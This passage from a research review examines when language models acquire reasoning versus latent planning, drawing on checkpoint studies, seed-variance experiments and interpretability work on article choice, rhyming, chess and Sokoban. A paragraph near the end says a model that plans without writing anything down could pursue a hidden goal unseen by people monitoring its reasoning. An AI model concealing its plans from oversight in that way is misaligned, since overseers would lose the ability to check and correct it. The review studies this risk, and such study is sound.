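Under the hypothesis, a model should also pass each part of a combined task no later than the combination. Liu and colleagues counted 76 cases, of which 54 fitted this pattern. In another 19, the model passed the combination before one of its parts (a weak inversion), and in three it passed the combination before both (a strong inversion). All three strong inversions involved finding a first letter, possibly because the simple version of that task uses whole sentences while the combined versions use single words. The simple version may therefore be harder than the step the combination requires.

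A model would tend to pass tests of the parts before tests of the combination even if combining them took no skill. Suppose a combined task has two operations that fail independently. To get 80% on the combination, the model needs about 89% on each operation, since 0.89 × 0.89 ≈ 0.8. It will therefore reach 80% on both parts before it reaches 80% on the whole. The result is thus as consistent with reasoning and planning growing together as with reasoning coming first.

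Another experiment by Liu and colleagues bears on whether combining is a separate skill. For each task, they averaged the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) just before it answered, using only prompts it got right. They then used the learning curves of tasks with similar activations to predict how accuracy on a combined task would rise during training. The predictions were good, with an average R² (the share of the variation they accounted for) between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model.

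When the researchers based their predictions on simple tasks alone, the typical error more than doubled, from about 11 to 24 percentage points. Their R², which measures whether two curves rise and fall together regardless of height, dropped only from about 0.75 to 0.69 on average. The simple tasks therefore seem to predict the curve's shape almost as well but to get its height wrong. The researchers read the larger error as a sign that combined tasks share something their parts lack. But much the same would happen if the success rate on a combined task were just the product of the success rates on its parts, so the result does not establish a separate skill of combination.

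None of the 91 tasks tests general planning or situational awareness. The multistep arithmetic problems spell out their steps ("Start with 10, subtract 3, then multiply by 4"), and each combined task uses one fixed chain of operations. No task gives the model a goal and leaves it to work out the steps, let alone revise them when something goes wrong. Some of the learning curves include a task labelled "opplan_solve", a name that suggests planning, but the lists of tasks do not define it. The study therefore supports "reasoning first" only by analogy. If simple reasoning comes before combined reasoning, combined reasoning may come before planning. Finding out would require different tests that look for latent planning in activations and for evaluation awareness in successive checkpoints.

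### Absolute and relative thresholds

The agreement between models depends on how one defines passing. For their main results, Liu and colleagues used an absolute threshold, the same score for every model. They also tried a relative threshold, a fraction of each model's best score on the task. For this comparison they used nine models, or 36 pairs, and a slightly different number of tasks.

| A task counts as passed when the model first reaches | Mean ρ | Lowest ρ | Highest ρ |
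|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy, held for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of its own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of its own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

For OLMo-2 13B and Pythia 1.4B, the correlation is 0.72 with an absolute threshold of 50% but only 0.09 with a threshold of half the best score. This can happen if, for example, a strong model masters both plurals and two-step arithmetic, while a weak one learns plurals but never exceeds 20% on arithmetic.

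| Model and task | Best score | Half of best | Reaches half of best at | Reaches 80% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, plurals | 100% | 50% | 30 billion tokens | 60 billion |
| Strong, arithmetic | 100% | 50% | 250 billion | 400 billion |
| Weak, plurals | 90% | 45% | 100 billion | 200 billion |
| Weak, arithmetic | 20% | 10% | 40 billion | Never |

The weak model learns arithmetic before plurals by the relative measure, while the strong model learns them in the opposite order. But the weak model counts as having learned arithmetic once it scores 10%, which is two right answers on Liu and colleagues' 20-question test. Both models learn plurals first by the absolute measure. Multiple-choice tasks make the problem with the relative measure worse. A model that guesses on five-option questions scores about 20% from the first checkpoint, so if 20% is also its best score, it passes the relative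 threshold before learning anything.

Liu and colleagues prefer absolute thresholds for this reason, and they are right to if the goal is to find out when a model becomes useful. A relative threshold shows when most of the learning took place, and the results are much less consistent across models. But an absolute threshold mixes timing with difficulty. A task may come late in the order because the model starts learning it late, or because the model starts early and improves slowly.

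A model can also pass an absolute threshold by luck. One of the logic tasks has only 12 true-or-false questions, so reaching 80% takes ten correct answers. A model guessing at random would do that about one time in fifty. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one lucky pass is about a third. The real risk is probably lower because successive checkpoints are not independent, and requiring three passes in a row removes most of it. The average correlation was still 0.79 under that stricter rule, so luck does not explain the agreement.

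Comparing the two abilities is harder when they differ in kind. Scores of 80% on word problems and 80% on office errands have no common scale. A researcher could make reasoning appear first in almost any model by setting a higher passing score for the errands or a lower one for the word problems.

### One skill, ten training runs

Liu and colleagues had one training run of each model. Changing the seed, a number that sets the random starting point, can change the result even if everything else stays the same. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used ten runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

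They gave the models four elementary tasks:

- finishing a string that has already appeared once in full
- completing a word from its earlier appearance in the text
- continuing a numbered list
- working out which of two people is receiving something

The main analysis used one prompt per task and counted a skill as present once the correct next token became the model's top prediction.

The same skill appeared at very different points in different runs, and in some runs of the smaller models it never appeared. On the string-copying task, all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low for a long time and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

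To find out what had changed, the researchers looked at attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on when processing the current one. They took the first checkpoint that gave the right answer and the checkpoint just before it. Then they replaced the earlier model's attention patterns with the later model's, first one head at a time, then in the 16 most influential heads together. This recovered most of the missing performance. In the string-copying task, one important head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token the model needed to copy.

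So the earlier model already had most of what it needed and mainly lacked a way to find the relevant information. However, the experiment goes back only one checkpoint and takes that missing part from the later model. It therefore identifies the last obstacle to a skill, which may not have been the largest.

In a second experiment, Baherwani and colleagues built a task out of equally hard parts. The model received 16 random bits and had to produce another 16, each of which depended on three of the input bits, so it had to learn one attention pattern of the same size for every output bit. Models learned the bits abruptly and one after another, but models trained with different random seeds learned them in different orders. There seems to be no natural order when all the parts are equally hard. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the correct patterns, the long delays disappeared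 and the model learned the whole task almost at once.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found similar randomness across model sizes. They trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that handled the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models got larger. Anyone who trained only one model at each size would probably have seen a sudden jump at the size where the typical run switched from failing to succeeding. But models with only one layer never handled the longer sums at any width tested.

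Some skills appear at a more consistent point in training. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), they appeared at nearly the same point across three seeds in each of six training set-ups, and that point was predictable from the batch size and the length of text the model saw at once. Nearly every kind of text contains repetition, which may be why models learn to use it early in every run. Baherwani and colleagues' word-completion task relies on the same mechanism, and even small models learned it fairly early.

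### How random timing can leave a stable order

Suppose that skill A appears after 100 billion tokens on average, skill B after 120 billion and skill C after 400 billion. Each skill's timing varies independently between runs, with a standard deviation of 30 billion tokens. B will then appear before A in about 32% of runs, but C will almost never appear before A. The average order over many runs will still be A, B, C.

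Liu and colleagues' tasks range from copying a string to three-step arithmetic, so most pairs are more like A and C than A and B. Neighbouring tasks can swap places without lowering the overall correlation much. The checkpoints are also too far apart to show small differences in timing. Liu and colleagues give the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, though 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. Pythia's later checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart, so two skills that Baherwani and colleagues could separate would often have the same emergence time in Liu and colleagues' data.

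Both results can therefore be true. Together they imply that one run is enough to show a gap between reasoning and planning if the gap is large compared with the variation between runs, but that a single run could show either order by chance if the gap is small.

In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed an influential early explanation of the average order. They suggested that models learn discrete skills, which they called quanta, starting with those that improve predictions the most. A model learns each skill abruptly, but the total improvement can still look smooth. If the k-th most useful skill reduces the model's prediction error by an amount proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant, then the reduction still to come after n skills is roughly proportional to n^−α, which is a smooth curve. Michaud's team identified continuing a numbered list as one of these skills,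 and Baherwani and colleagues confirmed that models learn it suddenly.

On this account, a skill's place in the order depends on how often the training text requires it. Chang, Tu and Bergen found such a pattern for single tokens in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained a 124-million-parameter model five times, changing the seed and the order of the data, and recorded how well each run predicted a million tokens. Runs learned frequent tokens earlier and more consistently. They counted a token as learned when the model's prediction was halfway between chance and its own best. This relative threshold distorts the comparison less than it does in Liu and colleagues' work, because five runs of the same size tend to end up about equally good.

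Frequency cannot be the only influence on the order in which skills appear, because the quanta hypothesis treats skills as independent and some skills clearly use others. But if frequency is a major influence, that supports "training decides", because a developer can change how often the training text requires planning.

### School mathematics, roughly in school order

*From Next-Token to Mathematics* (Mishra, Poesia and Goodman, 2024) tested narrow-domain reasoning in checkpoints of Pythia 12B, Amber and OLMo-2 7B. The test covered 44 skills, from kindergarten to eighth grade, in the Common Core, the mathematics curriculum that most American states use. The researchers generated new problems for each skill, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

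From early in training, the models did better on average on skills from earlier grades, although nobody had sorted the training data by grade. But there were exceptions. Models learned to evaluate small whole-number powers, a sixth-grade skill, very quickly, probably because there are few enough of them to memorise. They also learned to add decimals well before fractions. Adding 0.28 and 0.45 is much like adding 28 and 45, while adding 7/3 and 2/5 requires finding a common denominator first. So the order in which a model learns skills depends on how many reasoning steps they take and how easily it can memorise the answers, and it matches the school order only where these factors do. Memorising could also make a model seem better at planning than it is. A model may produce a good itinerary for a week in Rome early in training because it has read hundreds of them.

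Mishra and colleagues found that every skill improved smoothly, whereas Baherwani and colleagues found sudden jumps. The difference probably comes from averaging. Baherwani and colleagues followed one prompt at a time and found that different prompts for the same task jumped at different points in training. If a hundred problems each go from wrong to right suddenly, but at different moments, the average climbs gradually. A model can therefore learn individual problems abruptly even when its average score for mathematics or planning rises smoothly. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, also saw a mixture of sudden and gradual change in models' internal features. Most features began to form around one particular point in training, and more complex ones came later.

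The researchers also asked follow-up questions that changed a number in a problem or added a new fact. This is about as close as the study comes to testing revision. Models got better at the follow-ups as they got better at the original problems, but the gap between the two tended to widen during training. Mishra and colleagues suspect the gap widened because models solved harder problems later in training, and those problems have harder follow-ups. This explanation is plausible, so it remains unclear whether the ability to adapt an answer lags behind the ability to find one.

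### Changing the data and the later stages

Researchers can make skills appear earlier in training by changing the data. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a 254-million-parameter model on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal logical derivations, then on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. They tested it on 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks. It reached an average of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model trained without the derivations, and it finished at 87.4% against 77.3%. An equal amount of sorting and set exercises did not help, with a final score of 76.8%, so the content of the extra data mattered. The gains were uneven and clearest in word forms, reading comprehension and combined tasks. Training data can evidently change the gaps between when skills appear, although this experiment did not reverse the order of two abilities as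 different as reasoning and planning.

Timing within training may matter too. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in the same series where a model learned mathematics only from solutions without mistakes. The model did not learn to correct errors, and fine-tuning could not add the skill unless it lasted about as long as pretraining. Correcting an error in a solution is a small-scale version of revising a plan. If the result holds for larger models and broader tasks, a model that never reads about failures in pretraining could reason well and still be slow to learn planning. Some narrow reasoning also appears late. In the pretraining pipelines the paper examined, even the simplest two-hop reasoning, which links two facts, began to emerge only at 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens.

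The most systematic comparison of training stages is *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025), which trained more than 100 models from scratch, mostly with 1 or 4 billion parameters. The stages were general pretraining, continued pretraining on mathematics, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Without the mathematical pretraining, a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model solved 6% of a set of school word problems. With 42 billion tokens of mathematics, and 8 billion tokens of general text mixed in to limit forgetting, it solved 21%. Reinforcement learning could not replace the mathematical pretraining, and it made models that had skipped that stage worse on some measures.

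Reinforcement learning did help after the mathematical stage, and the gains extended to problems about code, logic and tables that were not part of the post-training. The "both together" answer depends on this kind of transfer, though here it was only from one type of reasoning to others. With longer reinforcement learning, the share of correct answers kept growing on problems the model could already sometimes solve, but the number of problems it could solve at least once in 16 attempts fell. In these small models, the later stage mostly made existing abilities more reliable. That alone could look like a new ability on long tasks, where gains in reliability at each step compound.

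A comparison of finished small and large models can give different results depending on how much the models were trained. With 80 billion tokens of pretraining, followed by the same later stages, the 4-billion-parameter models did no better at mathematics than the 1-billion-parameter ones. With 160 billion tokens, the larger fine-tuned model solved 22.0% of problems and the smaller one 12.8%.

Qi and colleagues also found a problem that affects every study of checkpoints. Developers normally lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, towards the end of a run. This improves the model, but a checkpoint from the middle of a run has not had that benefit. They compared a model that completed a 40-billion-token run with a checkpoint taken after 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run. The two scored nearly the same on simple language tests, at 49.4% and 49.1%.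 After the same fine-tuning, the completed model solved 18.0% of the easiest competition mathematics problems at least once in 16 attempts, while the checkpoint solved 9.4%.

So checkpoints understate what a model could do if its developers finished training at that point, and they seem to understate reasoning more than basic language skill. The measures differ, so the two gaps are not strictly comparable. But if the same holds for harder abilities, checkpoint studies will make those abilities appear later than they could, and the gap between narrow reasoning and planning could look longer than it is. EvoLM cannot be used to check this because it did not include models that use tools.

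## When do models begin to plan internally?

A language model writes one token at a time, but it may choose a later word in advance. If that choice also shapes the words leading up to it, the model is doing **latent planning**, or planning inside its activations without writing the plan down. Researchers have looked for latent planning in fully trained models of different sizes, so most of their evidence is about the order in which abilities appear as models get larger, not the order in which they appear during a training run.

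### Why reading a future word is not enough

Researchers often study planning with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. Even if a probe can predict a word the model will write ten tokens later, that doesn't by itself show that the model planned the word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict this model's output far ahead, though the model has nothing to plan. The paper shows that the same problem arises with real models.

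Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. Probes could partly predict the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Their F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was between 0.6 and 0.7 for Llama-3 8B. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had been following a plan stored there, the other animal should have appeared. It appeared less than 10% of the time, and the original animal usually stayed. One model introduced "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives would have suited many other animals.

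Hanna and Ameisen therefore require evidence of cause and effect, and they set two conditions for latent planning:

- **Forward planning:** a representation inside the model causes it to write a particular word or concept at least two tokens later.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that make the planned word fit.

A model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

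### Planning to write "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" rather than "a", the model needs some idea of the noun that follows. They tested Qwen-3, a family of open models, at five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Of the 458 sentences, 105 required "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time.

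For that reason they measured recall separately for each article, meaning how often the model wrote that article when it was the correct one. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a", so their recall of "an" was zero. Recall of "an" rose steadily through the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and passed 0.8 at 14 billion.

To find out how the 14B model did this, the researchers used transcoders. A transcoder is a network that imitates part of one of the model's layers using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable concept. The researchers then traced which features activated which others on the way to the output. The description activated features for "accountant", which activated features that made "an" more likely.

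They tested this account by changing the planning features. When a model had answered correctly, they set those features to zero, and "an" became less likely. When it had answered wrongly, they multiplied the features by five, and "an" became much more likely. Amplifying randomly chosen features didn't have this effect. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", which is expected if the model uses "a" by default and needs to plan only for "an".

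The result has two simpler explanations. The "accountant" features might raise the probability of "an" directly, because the model has learned to associate the two. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by amplifying the planning features while holding all the others fixed. The effect shrank considerably, so much of it passes through intermediate features. Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word. This is harder to rule out for articles, but much less plausible for a phrase like "there is 1 dog left", which they also tested.

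The 4B and 8B models seem to have an unreliable version of the same mechanism. When they wrongly wrote "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they correctly wrote "an", and amplifying the active ones often fixed the mistake. Recall can therefore rise gradually because a mechanism operates more and more often.

### Right number, wrong verb

The most relevant result on whether reasoning or planning comes first is from a counting task. The model is told that there were 5 dogs and 4 went away, and must complete a sentence about how many remain. The sentence has "is" or "are" just before the number, so the model needs the answer to the subtraction one word before it writes that number.

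To test whether the smaller models could do the subtraction, the researchers supplied the verb and let the model fill in the number. Every model always gave the correct number when the verb was right. When the verb was wrong, the smaller models still gave the correct number, writing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

| Qwen-3 model | Writes "an" when needed | Writes "is" when needed | Gives the right number after a wrong verb |
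|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Never | Fails | Almost always |
| 4B | Sometimes | Slightly below chance | Almost always |
| 8B | More often than 4B | Always | Almost always |
| 14B | More than 80% of the time | Always | Much less often |

Hanna and Ameisen describe this as a failure of models under 14B, but in their detailed results the 8B model always chose the right verb, which puts the boundary for this task lower. Models smaller than 8B could work out the answer but didn't use it to choose the word before it.

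When the researchers forced the 14B model to write "is", it tended to continue with "1" even if that was the wrong number. The smaller models continued with a number whether or not it agreed with the verb. The drop at 14B therefore reflects the larger model's sensitivity to the verb and does not mean that it is worse at subtraction.

This looks like a small example of reasoning before planning, but choosing the correct verb requires the subtraction, so the order could hardly have been reversed. Liu and colleagues' combined tasks had the same problem. The design does not determine the size of the gap between the two abilities, however, and that gap is large. The 0.6B model subtracts almost perfectly, but a model needs more than ten times as many parameters to choose the correct verb every time.

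Small models may also have gained little from learning the skill. If every pair of numbers in the test is equally common, the answer is 1 in only 8 of 36 pairs, so always writing "are" is right 78% of the time. A small model may also do the subtraction only when it reaches the number, after it has already written the verb.

Hanna and Ameisen also compared the Qwen-3 models with their base versions, which had been pretrained but not post-trained to follow instructions. The base models could also give the right number after the wrong verb. But none of them reached high recall of "is", even at 14B, while the post-trained models did from 8B upwards. So at those sizes, pretraining was enough for the models to do the subtraction, but they reliably used the answer to choose the verb only after post-training.

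The base models did slightly better than the instruction-tuned ones at choosing between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the data. Choosing an article resembles ordinary web text, while the counting task involves mathematics, which instruction tuning emphasises. This supports the view that training determines much of the gap between reasoning and planning.

Models did poorly on the Spanish version of the article test, in which they had to choose "el" or "la" before a noun. Their recall of "la" never rose above 0.6. The researchers found few planning features, and changing them had little effect, possibly because Qwen-3 is weaker in Spanish than in English or Chinese. In a small Chinese test, models had to choose a measure word, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread", before its noun. When the researchers swapped the planning features of one sentence for those of another,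 the measure word changed as expected in about 20% to 52% of cases, depending on the model. Latent planning therefore seems to develop one task at a time, starting with common and easy tasks, with somewhat different mechanisms for each.

### Planning a rhyme

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires planning one word ahead. Rhyming couplets can test planning several words ahead, because the end of the second line must rhyme with the end of the first.

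Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model of October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and the middle of the line changed to fit. The "rabbit" features had also promoted the word "like", which set up the comparison with a rabbit. This example meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

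The researchers also inserted features for an unrelated word, either "rabbit" or "green", at the line break of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In one poem, the description of moonlight changed from "illuminating the peaceful night" to "upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot couplet, the change worked only when they made it at the line break.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. They also say that their tools give satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their case studies are a biased sample. The work therefore shows that latent planning happens in this model, but not how often.

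The Qwen-3 models did much less planning. When Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 opening lines, the 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active and caused the model to retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line. When the researchers activated these features early, most of the models produced the rhyme more than two words too soon.

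Hanna and Ameisen then tested the two conditions, forward and backward planning, separately. To test forward planning, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and amplified those for a different one. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme up to 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test backward planning, they took second lines written with and without this intervention, removed the last word of each, and had the model finish them while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model reached the new rhyme about equally often from either line, so the intervention had altered the middle of the line without making the new rhyme more likely to follow.

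The larger models showed some planning over short phrases. Amplifying a feature for "night" could make a model write "in the night", adding "in the" to fit the target word. But planning several tokens ahead was still rare in the 14B model, where only about 10% of outputs contained the target word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to it. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that both kinds of planning improve with size but that forward planning develops faster.

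### How widespread is rhyme planning?

In contrast, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, call implicit planning "a universal mechanism", present in models with as few as a billion parameters. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with up to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged a model's activations over many first lines with each ending and subtracted one average from the other. Adding this difference at one position while the model read a new first line pushed its second line from one rhyme towards the other. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma-2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When pushed towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

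To test whether the earlier words prepared for the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then asked each model to supply the missing word. Every model chose the original rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line contained some hint of its ending, though the effect was weaker in smaller models. They also pushed models towards different answers to questions, and all 23 models changed how often they wrote "a" or "an" before the answer.

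These findings are more compatible with Hanna and Ameisen's than they first appear. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether small models choose the right article on their own, while Maar and colleagues tested whether an intervention can change the choice. A planning mechanism could respond to an intervention but be too weak to produce the right article by itself. Consistent with this, Hanna and Ameisen found planning features even in models that performed poorly.

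The tests of backward planning in couplets differ too. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so the model could find a rhyme from almost any second line, and small hints in the middle would have made little difference. Without the first line, the model has only those hints, and they may come very late in the line. In Gemma-2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carried most of the rhyme information in the examples they studied, usually with a significant effect only near the end. That fits with planning "in the night" as a phrase, which is much less than planning a whole line around "rabbit".

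The position of the intervention also matters. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model by intervening at the last word of the first line. But a model that doesn't plan ahead also has to use that word when it reaches the end of the second line, so changing it is much like changing the prompt. Intervening at the line break is a better test for a stored plan, and there the effect was pronounced only in Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B.

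In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined this difference in 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at the line break. In all three families, the largest model held more information about the rhyme at the line break than at the first word of the second line. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a line with a different rhyme, to see whether the model used that information.

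| Model | New rhyme after replacing activations at the last word | New rhyme after replacing activations at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3 27B relied on information at the line break to produce the rhyme. About halfway through its layers, that information moved there from the last word before the break, and five attention heads accounted for nearly all of the transfer. In the other models, a probe could detect the rhyme at the line break, but the models didn't use the information at that position. The animal stories also showed that a probe can detect information that doesn't affect a model's output.

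Size alone cannot explain the result, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3 27B. Ma and Rui don't know what in Gemma's design or training makes the difference. Their replacement experiments used only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between 67% and 2% is too large for the small sample to matter much. They measured only the final rhyme, so their results concern forward planning and do not show whether Gemma-3 27B chooses the rest of the line to lead up to the rhyme. A model can also rhyme well without storing a plan at the line break.

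### Planning on some tasks and improvising on others

Latent planning also varies within a single model. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) use criteria close to Hanna and Ameisen's. They look for an internal feature that points towards a later token, then suppress it at an earlier position. They count this as planning only if the suppression changes the next token and at least one token on the way to the target, and removes the target from the output.

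Given the carrot line that had led Claude to plan for the word "rabbit", Gemma-2 2B, a small open model, answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". This rhymes just as well, but none of the model's features met the criteria for planning. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last moment. A good rhyme, like a good chess move, therefore doesn't prove that a model planned ahead.

On short programming problems, the same model sometimes planned. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second item. Python numbers items from zero, so the second item is item 1, and the program needed to refer to it near the end of the line. A feature for that "1" was active several tokens earlier and led the model to write the comma needed before the sorting instruction. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its tests.

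The researchers ran their method on 60 problems that the instruction-tuned model had solved. They could classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The base model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. If its six failures had been spread over the 24 problems at random, all six would have been planning problems about one time in 78. The planning problems may have been harder, but a closer look at some of the failures suggested another cause. On one problem, the base model was planning towards two formulas at once, and it gave the right answer when the researchers suppressed the wrong one. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improved a planning ability that pretraining had already created.

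These programs are better evidence than the rhymes about the order of reasoning and planning, because writing correct code is narrow-domain reasoning. A 2-billion-parameter model used latent planning to do it, which fits the view that reasoning and planning develop together, at least for planning over a few tokens. But the method detected no plan on 11 of the problems the model solved, so solving hard problems doesn't always require this kind of planning.

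How far ahead a model prepares also depends on what its training task requires. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models either to continue strings from an artificial grammar or to find paths through a graph. They then measured how much knowing a model's activations on the prompt reduced uncertainty about its later activations as it chose each token, a quantity called mutual information.

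With the grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its starting level within ten tokens. On the path-finding task, it stayed high for later steps. On the shorter paths, the activations on the prompt held more information about the second intermediate stop than about the first, as one might expect from a model that works backwards from its destination. They also held 7.6 times as much information about a correct route that the model did not take as about a dead-end route. On longer paths, this ratio fell to 1.45.

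Mutual information is a statistical measure, so by Hanna and Ameisen's standard these results don't prove planning. They do suggest that models of the same design look further ahead when the task rewards it. Standard pretraining may reward it too little, because the model predicts each token from the real text so far, not from its own earlier choices. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway and the model can still predict the noun, so the mistake adds to its loss at only one token. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning, where a model continues from its own output, could encourage planning more. They did not test this, but if they are right, a gap between reasoning and latent planning after pretraining could narrow quickly in post-training.

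### Looking ahead without general reasoning

Some networks look ahead even though they can't read a sentence or solve a word problem. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network has 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, and it chooses a move after processing the board once.

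The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board on which Leela's preferred move changed. They then copied the activations for one square at a time from the altered board into the run on the original. Apart from the altered square and the correct move's destination, the square with the most effect was the one where the player's next move, after the opponent's reply, would land. At one layer, replacing that square's activations reduced the odds of the correct move, on average, by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The researchers also found an attention head that often carried information from that square to the destination of the immediate move. A probe could identify the later move with 92% accuracy.

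Information about a later move thus shapes an earlier one, much as in backward planning. However, Leela starts again from the new board each turn and keeps no record of the move it foresaw, so it shows look-ahead but not strategic planning under Ciancarini and Pareschi's distinction. Looking ahead was also especially likely to help in these puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela does it in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but that this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors, the network's general expectations about good moves, can override its look-ahead.

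A network trained on the puzzle game Sokoban comes closer to making a plan and keeping it. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid, and a bad push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the game works. They require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

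The researchers used probes on each square of the grid to read which way the agent expected to push a box from that square later in the game. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended the routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and in one case it dropped an appealing route that was blocked and built a longer one. When the researchers edited the plans, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. During training, the plans emerged at about the same time as the agent's ability to play better when given extra time to compute.

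These networks confirm that planning within one domain can develop before broad reasoning ability. They don't show that *general* planning can come before narrow reasoning, because working out which pushes lead to a solution is itself narrow reasoning. They also show that training on a task that penalizes short-sighted moves can produce planning in a small network. A language model may need to be much larger to plan a rhyme because it has so much else to learn and because training penalizes it so little for failing to plan.

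### From a planned word to a planned task

Claude's rabbit example shows that a model trained to predict the next token, with a fixed amount of computation for each one, can choose a word in advance and write towards it. This latent planning counters a common argument that such models can only improvise.

A model writing a couplet controls every word between the plan and the rhyme, and it already has all the information it needs to finish. When a model moves a firm's accounts to new software, an import can fail partway through, and the model may need information it didn't have at the start. These differences matter more than the length of the task. Of the networks discussed here, the Sokoban agent comes closest to revising a plan, but it can see the whole board and the rules never change. None of the language-model experiments tested whether a model notices that its plan has failed and makes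 a better one, as general planning requires.

A lack of latent planning is equally weak evidence that a model can't plan in the world, because a model can write its plan out, read it back and revise it, and a scaffold can store the plan for days. A small model that never prepares for "an" might still follow a written list of steps. The distinction matters for safety because people can monitor a written plan, whereas a model that could plan well without writing anything down might pursue a hidden goal without alerting anyone who reads its reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen study latent planning partly for this reason, and they found little complex latent planning in Qwen-3 models up to 14B.

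The studies also tested models much less capable than today's best. The largest open model has 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was a lightweight model even in 2024. None of the studies measured both latent planning and success at long tasks in the same models, so it remains unknown whether models that plan further ahead within a sentence do better at such tasks.

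## Has planning lagged behind reasoning across model generations?

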